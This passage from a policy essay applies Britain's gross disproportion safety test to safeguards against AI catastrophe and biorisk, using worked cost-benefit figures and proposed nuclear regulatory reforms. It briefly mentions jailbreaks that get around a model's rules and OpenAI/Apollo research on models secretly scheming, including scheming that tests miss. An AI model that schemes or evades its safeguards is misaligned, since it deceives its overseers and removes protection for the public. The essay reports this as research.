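| Follow-up medians, sceptics and concerned group | 1 in 65,000 to 1 in 390 | £900,000 to £155 million |
| Follow-up, individual extremes | 1 in 78 million to 1 in 140 | £800 to £430 million |

Which forecasts assessors admit can matter as much as how they use them. If they count only the tournament's two medians, the £50 million safeguard is not contested, because both groups would let the company refuse it. If they count the two camps of the follow-up, it is contested. If they count every individual forecast, even the £50,000 safeguard is contested, because the participant who gave a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe by 2100 would not make a company spend more than about £800 a year on it.

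### Changing the disproportion factor

A regulator could not settle the £50 million case by fixing the disproportion factor at 1 or 10, because £50 million falls within the contested range at both values. The range runs from £60,000 to £60 million at a factor of 1, and from £600,000 to £600 million at a factor of 10. A larger factor moves the range towards more expensive safeguards without narrowing it. The upper end remains a thousand times the lower end because *D*, *r* and *L* cancel, leaving only the ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities.

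The factor can still determine the outcome of a particular case when the estimates are closer together. On the concerned group's median, the £50 million safeguard has an expected benefit of about £15.5 million a year. At a factor of 3, both camps would let the company refuse it. Raising the factor to 4 creates a dispute, because the concerned group would then require the safeguard and the sceptics would not.

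Disagreement about the factor widens the range, so that the upper end is now ten thousand times the lower one. An assessor who combines the lowest probability with a factor of 1 would set the limit at £60,000 a year, and one who combines the highest probability with a factor of 10 would set it at £600 million.

HSE customarily applies a factor of 2 to low risks to the public and 10 to high ones, which widens the range further, to between £120,000 and £600 million.

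If the factor rises with risk, the dispute can also shift from what the probability is to whether it counts as low or high. The break-even probability of the £50 million safeguard is 1 in 240 at a factor of 2 and 1 in 1,200 at a factor of 10. Suppose the regulator draws the line between low and high risk at 1 in 500 a year. Anyone with an estimate above that line applies a factor of 10 and requires the safeguard. Below the line, the factor is 2 and the safeguard is not required, so 1 in 500 becomes the break-even probability. HSE's rules of thumb give no figure for the line between low and high risk, so whoever draws it would decide whether the safeguard is required.

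### Can the test justify almost any decision?

A critic could argue that inputs this flexible let the test justify almost any decision about AI. Nobody appears to have published that whole argument, but each of its premises has supporters. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the published probabilities, as do Koessler and colleagues. HSE expects duty holders to have limited information even about ordinary industrial accidents, including their frequency and potential death toll. It also leaves the disproportion factor to inspectors' judgement. According to guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the law frames such duties qualitatively, usually as a test of reasonableness.

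British nuclear engineers already complain about the result. In 2025 the government asked the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, to review nuclear regulation. According to its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, regulators often make costly decisions out of proportion to the actual risk. The taskforce had found earlier that many of the people it consulted wanted ALARP re-evaluated, partly because duty holders and regulators interpreted "reasonably practicable" differently. The Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation what needs to change* describes a similar drift, in which people increasingly take ALARP to mean as low as the regulator will permit, which may make over-compliance a rational response.

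The complaint in the nuclear industry is that the test demands too much, whereas the worry about AI would more likely be that it demands too little, because the companies building the models would make the first estimate of the probability. These complaints could both be true of the same test, because within the contested range the verdict depends on who has the power to choose the estimate. In the nuclear industry that is often a cautious regulator, but for AI it could be a developer in a hurry.

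A dispute about radiation doses shows how this can happen even in a mature industry. ONR's guidance sets a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's dose from nuclear sites, while the average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) blames the target for safety upgrades with no health benefits. Yet the government keeps the standard model of radiation harm, in which risk is proportional to dose and any dose carries some risk. On that model, every reduction has some benefit, however small. The dispute is therefore about whether the benefit is worth the cost, which is the question the gross disproportion test is supposed to answer.

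The critic is right about safeguards like the £50 million one. The formula even makes manipulation easier, since a company can work out the break-even probability before choosing its estimate. At a factor of 10, the company can refuse the safeguard if its estimate is below 1 in 1,200 a year, or about 6% by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered a much larger disaster and gave a median probability of 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If similar figures applied here, a company could refuse the safeguard by assuming slow progress and a regulator could impose it by assuming rapid progress, both citing the same panel.

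The claim fails for safeguards outside the contested range. A company that refused the £50,000 safeguard at a factor of 10 would have to defend an annual probability below 1 in 1.2 million, less than a tenth of the lowest estimate in the hypothetical range. A regulator who imposed the £1 billion safeguard would have to defend a probability above 1 in 60 a year, which compounds to about 15% over a decade and about 70% by 2100. Some people might defend a probability that high. Irving's coin toss estimate, if he meant it for the next twenty years, would be more than 3% a year. The example excludes such an estimate by assumption, but a real regulator would have to explain why she excluded it.

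Some comparisons do not depend on the probability. Suppose one safeguard removes 30% of the probability of catastrophe for £50 million a year, and another removes 20% of it for £10 million. The second removes more than three times as much risk per pound, whatever the probability is. The sceptic and the pessimist can agree that a company should start with the second, even if they disagree about whether it should then add the first.

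At a factor of 10, the break-even probability is 1 in 1,200 a year for the first safeguard and 1 in 4,000 for the second. If a company adopts the first because it accepts that the test requires it, it has accepted a probability of at least 1 in 1,200 a year, so it cannot refuse the second on the ground that catastrophe is too unlikely. It would need another reason, such as the first safeguard already stopping most of what the second would stop.

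A safeguard can also leave the contested range if its savings offset part of its cost. HSE wants duty holders to subtract any savings unrelated to health and safety from the cost of a measure. If a £50 million monitoring system also prevented £49.95 million a year in fraud and outages, its net cost would be £50,000, and every assessor in the example would require it. Few safeguards are likely to recover so much of their cost, but smaller savings could be enough for one that costs slightly more than £600,000, the lower end of the contested range at a factor of 10.

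So the test can't settle decisions about safeguards that cost between £600,000 and £600 million a year, though it settles the rest. That range probably includes many of the measures that a large AI company would seriously argue about.

### Replacing "gross" with "proportionate"

British law may soon change the gross disproportion test. Lloyd Nail of the law firm Burges Salmon recalls one reason in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (2025). In *Baker v Quantum* (2011), a Supreme Court judge called the test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording", because the statute required an employer to do only what was reasonably practicable. The judge presented this as his own view, and regulators have continued to use the test. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026) describes the case law as conflicting.

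The Taskforce took up the point in its eighth recommendation, which proposed regulations under the 1974 Act to replace the gross disproportion test with a test of whether a measure is proportionate. According to 39 Essex Chambers, a duty holder would have to consider the nature of the hazard, the likelihood and scale of the impact, the cost, time and difficulty of the measure, relevant policy guidance, and whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity. Burges Salmon had an interest in the outcome, because it had proposed a test to the Taskforce that Nail describes as substantively identical to the recommended one.

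The Taskforce's wording includes no ratio. The simplest reading of "proportionate" is that costs should not exceed benefits, which sets *D* at 1. For the hypothetical catastrophe, a move from a factor of 10 to a factor of 1 would have these effects:

| Annual cost of the safeguard | Verdict at *D* = 10 | Verdict at *D* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to £60,000 | Every assessor requires it | Every assessor requires it |
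| £60,000 to £600,000 | Every assessor requires it | Contested |
| £600,000 to £60 million | Contested | Contested |
| £60 million to £600 million | Contested | Every assessor allows refusal |
| Over £600 million | Every assessor allows refusal | Every assessor allows refusal |

The reform would end the argument about some expensive safeguards by letting companies refuse them. But it would start an argument about cheaper safeguards that every assessor currently requires, and the £50 million safeguard would remain contested. A gentler standard therefore would not make the test easier to decide, at least where the main dispute is over the probability.

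A list of factors could also make matters worse. Assessors would still need a view of the probability, because likelihood is on the list, and they would no longer have even a customary limit on the disproportion factor. The last factor would raise a further dispute for AI, because a developer could almost always argue that a delay or restriction prevents a desirable activity, and people disagree about the value of advanced AI nearly as much as about its dangers.

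The UK government accepted the principle of all 47 of the Taskforce's recommendations, but its detailed response of March 2026 is ambiguous about this one. In the main text, the government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, which suggests that the phrase would survive. In the annex, it promised to clarify the definition of proportionality, "having regard to" the Taskforce's suggestions. The response also reverses the case-law test by describing a measure as necessary unless its *benefit* is grossly disproportionate to its cost. Taken literally, that would excuse employers from the safeguards that do the most good for the least money.

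The government also promised that any change would maintain the protection of workers and the public. A factor of 1 is hard to reconcile with that promise, because employers could then refuse measures that cost between one and ten times their benefit, which a factor of 10 would have required. A definition that writes something like the customary factors into law would fit the promise better. It would also help a little with AI. In the example, if the law fixed a single value, it would end the dispute over the factor and reduce the ratio between the ends of the contested range from ten thousand to a thousand, but the dispute over the probability would remain.

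As of early December 2026, the government appears not to have published the regulations or the consultation on them, which it had promised for the summer. The King's Speech in May announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill, but its contents were still largely unknown when 39 Essex Chambers described it in July. The barristers thought the Bill might need to amend the 1974 Act or supply the power to make the regulations. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that at the end of September the Centre for British Progress found significant headway on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. In November, *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026) reported that the government still planned to finish the overhaul by the end of 2027. For now, duty holders still work with the wording from *Edwards*.

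A new definition might never apply to AI. In a statement to the UK Parliament, a minister described the change as a clarification of how proportionality applies in the nuclear industry. But 39 Essex Chambers expect the Taskforce's version to affect every high-hazard industry under the 1974 Act, and a future AI regulator would probably adopt whatever definition the nuclear industry had tested.

A companion proposal could do more to make the easy cases disputable. The Taskforce wanted the government to treat any risk at or below the "broadly acceptable" level as already ALARP, unless there were compelling reasons not to. The government asked an expert panel to consider this for nuclear sites and to report by June 2026. Wangmo reports that some of the promised clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late by the end of September. If an AI regulator copied the rule, a company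 with a low enough estimate of the probability of catastrophe could treat its model's risk as broadly acceptable and skip the comparison of costs and benefits. It could then refuse the £50,000 safeguard, even though every assessor in the example would have required it under the gross disproportion test.

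## What a safeguard removes, what a catastrophe costs and whose costs count

The assessors in the £50 million example disagreed only about the probability of catastrophe. Real assessors would also disagree about how much of that probability the safeguard removes, how much harm a catastrophe would do and which costs to count. These disagreements can widen the contested range, narrow it, or shift it so far that an ordinary safeguard falls outside it.

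### Opposite estimates, same reduction

The test weighs how much a safeguard reduces the risk, so the total risk matters mainly as an upper limit on that reduction. Two people who disagree widely about the total can therefore agree about the safeguard, as the first two rows of this table show for a catastrophe that would cost £20 billion.

| Assessor | Probability by 2100 | Share the safeguard removes | Risk reduction (percentage points) | Value of the reduction |
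|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist who doubts the safeguard | 20% | 0.1% | 0.02 | £4 million |
| Sceptic who trusts the safeguard | 0.1% | 20% | 0.02 | £4 million |
| Pessimist who trusts the safeguard | 20% | 20% | 4 | £800 million |
| Sceptic who doubts the safeguard | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0001 | £20,000 |

In the last two rows, the assessors' estimates of the probability and of the share each differ by a factor of 200, so their valuations differ by a factor of 40,000.

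Whether disagreements over the probability of catastrophe and over how much a safeguard removes cancel or compound depends on why people disagree. Someone who fears that very capable AI will get round human controls will probably think that most safeguards remove little of the risk. Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely because ordinary precautions work will credit those precautions with removing a lot, so the two disagreements partly cancel. With misuse, they are more likely to compound. Someone who doubts that chatbots help terrorists will think that AI adds little risk and that a safeguard on the chatbot removes little, while someone who thinks the chatbot supplies a skill terrorists lack will disagree on both points.

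Total risk still has some effect on the verdict through the disproportion factor. Suppose the pessimist and the sceptic who both value the safeguard's benefit at £4 million follow HSE's custom. She thinks the risk is high and applies a factor of 10, so she would make the company spend up to £40 million, while he thinks it is low and applies a factor of 2, so he would stop at £8 million. If the safeguard cost £20 million, they would reach opposite verdicts even though they agree about what it achieves.

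### What experts think biological safeguards would remove

Most surveys of AI risk cover only the total risk. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) instead asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. They also asked how far safeguards would bring that risk back down. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 59% of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the generalists' results were similar to the experts'.

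| Condition | Median expert's annual probability |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The last row combines several safeguards. Companies would have to keep the weights of frontier models (the numbers that make up a trained model) to themselves and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's rules. Major economies would also have to require sellers of synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders.

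Going by the medians, the package lowers the annual probability by 0.85 percentage points. That is about two thirds of the total risk and nearly nine tenths of the part that AI added. At £2 million per death, it is worth at least £1.7 billion a year, so at a factor of 10 the package could cost £17 billion a year before anyone could refuse it. (Subtracting one median from another is a rough method, since the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the next.)

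No single duty holder can put this whole package in place, however. A developer can protect its own model against jailbreaks, but it can't stop a rival from publishing its weights or make DNA sellers screen orders. It needs to know what its own safeguard adds to what others are doing, and the panel's figures don't show the effect of each safeguard separately. Jailbreak protection would add little if screening already stopped most attackers, and it might add almost nothing if a rival had released an equally capable model with open weights.

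The 0.85-point figure is also based on the assumption that AI has already given half of non-experts the ability to synthesise influenza. AI has advanced faster than the panel expected in at least one respect. Most members thought it would not match the virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. However, good performance on a test turned out not to ensure that a model could help a novice with laboratory work.

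Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks and the necessary materials to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had language models from the summer of 2025, a few of which had their biological safeguards removed. In the internet-only group, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% in the group with models, a difference well within chance. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict these results, as they report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median predictions were 12% for the internet-only group and 27% for the group with models.

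This later survey also shows how much individuals differ, which the institute's published medians for the 2025 panel do not. Parry and colleagues asked a different group about a slightly broader event, a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more. Even the middle half of the estimates therefore spans a factor of 200, slightly more than the gap between the two camps' medians on AI catastrophe.

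Unlike those two camps, the biology forecasters moved closer together. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%, and the range covered by the middle half of the estimates narrowed notably. The forecasters had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial may not explain all of the change.

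The trial helps in estimating how much risk a safeguard removes. If a model gives novices no practical help, stopping it from answering their questions removes no risk, at least from novices. When Parry and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a future trial in which models raised the novices' success rate from 5% to 25%, the median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A safeguard that cancelled the help completely would then lower the estimated risk by about 0.4 percentage points. A regulator could repeat the trial with current models to see which case applies, but could do much less to measure the probability of extinction.

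### Building the estimate from parts

A developer can also calculate a safeguard's effect by combining smaller estimates. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes one method. Testers measure how long it takes to find ways around a model's safeguards, and the developer estimates how many would-be attackers that effort would deter. The developer then works out the remaining risk and subtracts the risk that would exist if it had never deployed the model.

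The gross disproportion test instead uses the risk from the deployed model without the safeguard minus the risk with it. The method calculates both risks as intermediate steps, but its final result can be misleading. A result close to zero could mean either that the model was never dangerous and the safeguard is therefore worthless, or that the safeguard is preventing thousands of deaths.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated how much risk there would be for a safeguard to remove from one threat, an individual or very small group that engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. He multiplied the number of people with relevant training by the share who could make a virus, the share who would escape detection, the share who would try, the chance that an epidemic took off and the number of people it would kill. He then supposed that AI enabled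 another 10% of science graduates to synthesise influenza and helped them plan an attack. Under that assumption, the annual probability of an epidemic rose from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

The extra deaths would be valued at about $100 billion a year using the American government's figure of $8.75 million per life, and Righetti's range is $10 billion to $1 trillion. He assumed no additional safeguards, so these figures are the most that safeguards against this threat could be worth.

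A hundredfold range may not change the verdict of a cost comparison. At a disproportion factor of 10, a safeguard that costs $50 million a year is required if it prevents at least $5 million of expected harm a year. At the bottom of Righetti's range, it would have to remove only 0.05% of the added risk to do that. Even at a factor of 1, it would have to remove only 0.5%. Anyone whose estimate falls within the range should therefore require the safeguard unless it is nearly useless.

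That holds only for a model that has crossed both of Righetti's capability thresholds. At the bottom of the range and with a factor of 10, someone who thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that a particular model had crossed them would need the safeguard to remove half of the added risk. The dispute is then about what the model can do, which is at least partly testable.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model and reached similar or somewhat lower medians. They had read his draft first, which may have moved their estimates closer to his. Their uncertainty grew with each step of the calculation, from about one order of magnitude for the number of people able to make a virus to two for the chance of an epidemic and three for expected deaths.

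*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) includes the safeguard in its formula for harm from cyberattacks. The formula multiplies the number of attacks by the chance of success, the harm per success and exposure, a number for how widely the developer shares the model. Exposure is 1 for public access through an API, the interface through which outside programs use a model, and lower for tighter access. On the paper's central assumptions, a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that unrestricted public access would add about $67 billion of harm a year.

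The 1.5% is a target for auditors, and Anterola and colleagues stress that it does not show that any existing access scheme achieves such a reduction. They describe all their parameter values as their own starting assumptions, with the weakest support for the effect of access restrictions. Their figure for worldwide cybercrime damage without AI is $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If the added harm is proportional to that figure, the target ranges from about 7.5% at the low end of the interval to 0.75% at the high end. The evidence on capability is also thin. One model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from 3% to 56%. For biological risks, Anterola and colleagues judged the evidence too weak to support a numerical threshold.

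Better measurement would reduce some of the uncertainty about how much risk a safeguard removes. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that safeguards work better in some settings than others, and that there are few shared ways to measure their real-world performance. For now, modellers use expert judgement where measurements are missing. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), for instance, uses structured surveys of experts to convert a model's capabilities into the parameters of a risk calculation, with a confidence interval for each estimate.

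The share of risk that a safeguard removes is hardest to estimate when the danger comes from the AI system itself. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. A training method reduced the rate of scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%. But the scheming that matters for a catastrophe may be the kind that tests fail to detect, and the training might reduce that kind by much less than 90%. A pessimist and a sceptic could therefore accept the same test results and still disagree by a large factor about how much the training reduces the risk.

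### Infinite and finite losses

Feakins and colleagues raise the possibility that an existential catastrophe counts as an infinite loss. If it does, every finite cost is proportionate, even for a safeguard that lowers the probability by one in a trillion. The sceptic and the pessimist would then both require every safeguard that helps at all, so their dispute over probability would no longer affect the test. But a company would have no way to choose between safeguards, because one that halves the risk and one that removes a millionth of it would have the same infinite benefit. And if a measure might backfire, for example because a delay lets a less careful rival take the lead, the assessor would have to subtract one infinity from another, which has no defined result. Feakins and colleagues suggest that ALARP can ease the difficulty, but it can do so only if the company judges a safeguard's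 benefit by something other than probability times severity.

The obvious finite alternative is to multiply the value of one life by the number of people who would die. At £2 million each, the deaths of 8 billion people come to £16 quadrillion, more than a hundred times what the world produces in a year. The next table applies this method to a safeguard that removes 30% of the risk, with a disproportion factor of 10. It uses the median probabilities from the sceptics and the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up, about 1 in 65,000 and 1 in 390 a year. For the two largest losses, it assumes that the catastrophe these groups forecast would kill everyone counted.

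| Deaths counted | Loss | Contested range of annual costs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | £20 billion | £900,000 to £155 million |
| Population of Britain, about 70 million | £140 trillion | £6.5 billion to £1.1 trillion |
| Population of the world, about 8 billion | £16 quadrillion | £740 billion to £120 trillion |
| Infinite loss | Infinite | None: every finite cost is required |

The two camps disagree about whether to require the £50 million safeguard against a disaster that kills 10,000 people, but both would require it against extinction, even if they counted only British lives. In practice, the finite valuation is nearly as demanding as the infinite one, since no developer is likely to face a safeguard that costs £740 billion a year. If the whole world's population counts, the median sceptic would require the £50 million safeguard as long as it removed at least 1/49,000 of the risk. A company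 that wanted to refuse it would therefore do better to deny that it has any effect on extinction than to argue about the probability.

The test deals with small reductions in risk, so it can use the value of a statistical life, which reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. Economists might object to the multiplication because this value doesn't measure what humanity would pay to avoid certain death, which could hardly be more than everything it owns, but the test doesn't need that figure. At £2 million per life, a cut of 0.02 percentage points is worth £400 to each person, which many people in Britain would consider a reasonable price. Billions of poorer people could not pay it, so using British values everywhere overstates what the world would spend. Using lower values for poorer people would reduce the total, but it would also treat their deaths as less important.

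Discounting future benefits would leave the £50 million safeguard far below the contested range for extinction, even if it reduced their value to a tenth. HSE allows duty holders to discount future health and safety benefits by at most 1.5% a year (its figure for 2003), which would reduce the value of preventing a death in 2090 to about 39% of its value today. HSE also advises caution when discounting over more than 50 years weakens the case for a safeguard. Counting the future generations who would never be born would instead raise the value of preventing extinction, possibly by many orders of magnitude.

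For smaller catastrophes, the size of the loss is more likely to change a verdict. Righetti found that most of his sources put the average death toll of a large epidemic between 1 million and 4.5 million, but this fell to between 400,000 and 1.1 million when he left out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people. Much of the expected loss thus comes from the worst and least likely events, and the decision whether to include them can change a safeguard's calculated benefit several-fold.

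The economist Charles Jones has worked on how much should be spent to reduce existential risk from AI. A society answering that question weighs everyone's lives against everyone's money. The gross disproportion test also includes everyone's lives, but only one organisation's money.

### Whose costs count

HSE requires a duty holder to count every reduction in risk to workers, the public and the wider community as a benefit, but allows it to count only the costs it incurs itself. A company may include the price of installing and operating a safeguard, business lost during a shutdown made solely to install it, and continuing losses if the safeguard slows production. It may not include costs that fall on members of the public.

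At a chemical plant this rarely matters much, because customers can usually buy the same chemical elsewhere. Delaying a frontier AI model could deprive the public of much more, such as earlier medical research or useful software. The developer's accounts include some of that loss as missing revenue, but they leave out any benefits beyond what customers would have paid.

Suppose that three months of extra testing would prevent £100 million of expected harm, but would cost the developer £200 million in sales and the public £2 billion in lost benefits. Under HSE's rule the cost is twice the benefit, so at a disproportion factor of 10 the developer has to do the testing. If the public's losses counted, the cost would be 22 times the benefit and the developer could refuse. The break-even probability would be 11 times as high. Assessors could therefore agree on the probability, the risk reduction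 and the value of a life, and still reach opposite verdicts because they disagreed about whose costs count.

There is a good case for keeping the rule. "Sacrifice" in *Edwards* most naturally means the owner's own sacrifice. The rule also makes the calculation easier to check, because an inspector can examine a company's accounts, but nobody can audit a claim that a model will cure diseases or add a percentage point to economic growth. If such benefits counted, developers would have every reason to inflate them, and the test would have a second input as speculative as the probability of catastrophe. Finally, many of the people who would die in a catastrophe never used the model or agreed to the risk.

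HSE's treatment of lost production also supports the rule. If a safety measure on an oil platform delays extraction, the oil is still in the ground, so the operator may count mainly the interest on the postponed income. Much of what the public loses when a company delays an AI model is also only postponed, whereas a catastrophe could be permanent. The developer's own lost sales may never be recovered, because rivals may overtake a model within months, and HSE would let the developer count those losses in full. But if a duty holder refuses a measure largely because of such losses, HSE expects it to show that better scheduling would not change the conclusion. An AI developer might have to show that it could not have run the safety tests alongside its other preparations for release.

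The argument against the rule is that it can require a measure that does more harm than good. A regulator who ignored the loss of £2 billion in public benefits to prevent £100 million of harm would make the public worse off on those figures, and the disproportion factor would increase the error. The factor exists to make a company spend more of its own money on other people's safety, and that reason does not obviously justify making the public give up benefits for its own protection. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's proposed test would allow for lost public benefits, because it includes whether a measure might prevent a desirable activity.

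The objection is strongest when the delay would cause deaths, because a patient who dies when a treatment arrives three months late loses more than three months' use of it. One answer would be to keep HSE's cost rule and subtract these deaths from the safeguard's benefit, since a measure that saves some people and kills others reduces risk only by the difference. If the extra testing prevented 50 expected deaths, worth £100 million, and the delay caused 20, the benefit would fall to £60 million. The developer's £200 million cost would then be 3.3 times the benefit, so at a factor of 10 it would still have to do the testing. To avoid it, the developer would have to show that the delay would cause more than 40 deaths, with evidence at least as good as the regulator's evidence for the 50.

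## Sensitivity analysis and the burden of proof

The sensitivity analysis that HSE expects of a duty holder varies the inputs to the test to show which disagreements affect the result. It can't establish how likely an AI catastrophe is. If the result is contested, reaching a verdict also requires a rule for who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and under British safety law that is usually the duty holder.

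### Changing the inputs

A sensitivity analysis needs a starting estimate. For the catastrophe that kills 10,000 people, the defensible estimates ran from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 a year. Their geometric midpoint is about 1 in 3,200 a year, which is 32 times the lowest estimate and 1/32 of the highest. At that probability, a safeguard that removes 30% of the risk has an expected benefit of about £1.9 million a year.

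The table gives the ratio of cost to benefit for two safeguards. At a factor of 10, a ratio above 10 allows refusal.

| Change to the inputs | £50 million safeguard | £1 billion safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 527 |
| Probability falls to 1 in 100,000 | 833 | 16,700 |
| Probability rises to 1 in 100 | 0.8 | 17 |
| Safeguard removes 90% of the risk | 8.8 | 176 |
| Catastrophe kills 30,000 people | 8.8 | 176 |
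| Probability is 1 in 100 and safeguard removes 90% | 0.3 | 5.6 |

The case for refusing the £50 million safeguard is fragile, because several of these changes reverse the verdict on their own. No single change does so for the £1 billion safeguard, but the company has to adopt it if the probability is 1 in 100 and the safeguard removes at least half of the risk. A company that varied one input at a time would miss this and could report that its refusal was robust.

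An analyst can work backwards to the value of an input at which the verdict changes, instead of trying every combination. The break-even probability is one such value (1 in 1,200 a year for the £50 million safeguard and 1 in 60 a year for the £1 billion one). The same method works for the other inputs, such as the share of the risk a safeguard removes. At the midpoint probability, the company would have to adopt the £50 million safeguard if it removed at least 79% of the risk, but could refuse the £1 billion safeguard even if it removed all of the risk.

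HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) recommends sensitivity analysis mainly for uncertainty caused by sparse data, and as a way to decide which research to do first. It treats doubts about the model behind a calculation separately. When nobody can test the rival models, expert judgement is paramount, and confidence depends on how the assessors choose the experts and manage their biases. Most of the dispute about AI catastrophe is of this kind. Varying the probability between two experts' figures does not show which expert has the better model of how advanced AI would behave.

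### Deciding by the break-even value

Richard Posner, then an American appeals judge, worked backwards in a similar way in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). *The Big One* (Parson, 2007) explains that Posner thought cost-benefit analysis useful for catastrophic risks even when the probabilities were little better than guesses. One of his methods, "inverse" cost-benefit analysis, divides what a government spends on preventing a catastrophe by the loss the catastrophe would cause. The result is the probability at which the spending would break even if it removed the whole risk.

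Asteroids make a good test, because astronomers can estimate the true probability of an impact. Bailey, in *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk*, puts humanity's annual spending on this risk at perhaps $4 million. If an impact that killed everyone would be a loss of £16 quadrillion, spending $4 million a year to eliminate the risk implies an annual probability of about 1 in 5 billion. Parson gives the actual rate of such impacts as one every 50 to 100 million years. So either the money removed only 1 or 2% of the risk, or humanity was spending far too little. Calculating the probability that would justify a decision therefore doesn't establish that the probability is correct.

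Posner also considered a hypothetical accident in which a particle accelerator creates a "strangelet", a particle that converts nearby matter, and eventually the Earth, into more of itself. Physicists put an upper limit on the probability from the fact that the Moon has survived billions of years of bombardment by cosmic rays. One team's limit was 1 in 500 million a year. Another's was 1 in 500,000, with alternative assumptions giving 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 500 billion. At a disproportion factor of 10, a measure that eliminated the risk could cost up to £3.2 trillion a year on the highest limit and £320,000 on the lowest.

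Those limits differ from each other by more than the two camps' estimates for AI do, but they rest on an observation. No comparable observation limits the probability of AI catastrophe, because the safe operation of today's models is weak evidence that much more capable ones would be safe. Parson found Posner's conclusions about individual risks persuasive, but thought they depended on arguments specific to each risk and that the general method was thin.

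When American agencies cannot quantify a regulation's benefits, they use break-even analysis to work out how large those benefits would have to be to justify the costs (Sunstein 2013, *Nonquantifiable*). Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* adapts one of Sunstein's examples, in which a project has $60 million of benefits and $55 million of quantifiable costs. An unquantified harm would have to exceed $5 million to make the project a bad one, and officials may be able to judge whether it does without valuing it precisely.

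Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, covers both values that are hard to measure, such as dignity, and cases where the obstacle is a lack of knowledge, as it is with AI. He considers break-even analysis most useful when an agency can give a lower or upper bound. A regulator would need only an upper bound below 1 in 60 a year for the £1 billion safeguard, but would need one below 1 in 1,200 for the £50 million safeguard, and many published estimates exceed 1 in 1,200. Revesz (2014), in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, welcomed break-even analysis as long as it did not divert effort from measuring the benefits.

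When the break-even value falls inside the range of defensible estimates, the outcome depends on who has to justify the decision. An American agency generally has to show that a rule's benefits justify its costs, so unresolved doubt counts against the rule. Under ALARP, the same doubt favours the safeguard, because the duty holder has to show that its cost is grossly disproportionate.

### HSE's factor-of-3 rule

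HSE applies this preference for safety to uncertain inputs. According to its cost-benefit checklist, some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more. If a measure's ratio of cost to benefit exceeds the disproportion factor by less than the uncertainty in an input, the result is not "a compelling indication" that the company may refuse the measure. This does not apply if the company has already used the extreme value of the input. Otherwise the company must justify its range or show that its inputs were conservative.

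In HSE's chemical plant example, eliminating the explosion risk was worth £9,283. A £150,000 safeguard would cost about 16 times that benefit. This is only 1.6 times a disproportion factor of 10, so the company has no compelling case for refusing the safeguard. A £300,000 safeguard would cost about 32 times the benefit, or 3.2 times the factor, which is enough to justify refusing it.

This amounts to applying the test at the highest credible risk. Suppose the company's estimate of the probability is *p*, and the true value could credibly be *F* times higher. The company's case for refusal is compelling only if

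*C / (p × r × L) > F × D*

and dividing both sides by *F* gives

*C / (F × p × r × L) > D*

The second line is the ordinary gross disproportion test with *F × p*, the highest credible probability, in place of *p*.

In the AI example, the midpoint estimate could be too low by a factor of about 32. The company therefore cannot justify refusing the £50 million safeguard, because its ratio of 26 is only 2.6 times the threshold of 10. It can still refuse the £1 billion safeguard, whose ratio of 527 is about 53 times the threshold. Under the rule, the company would have to adopt every such safeguard that costs up to £600 million a year, the upper end of the contested range.

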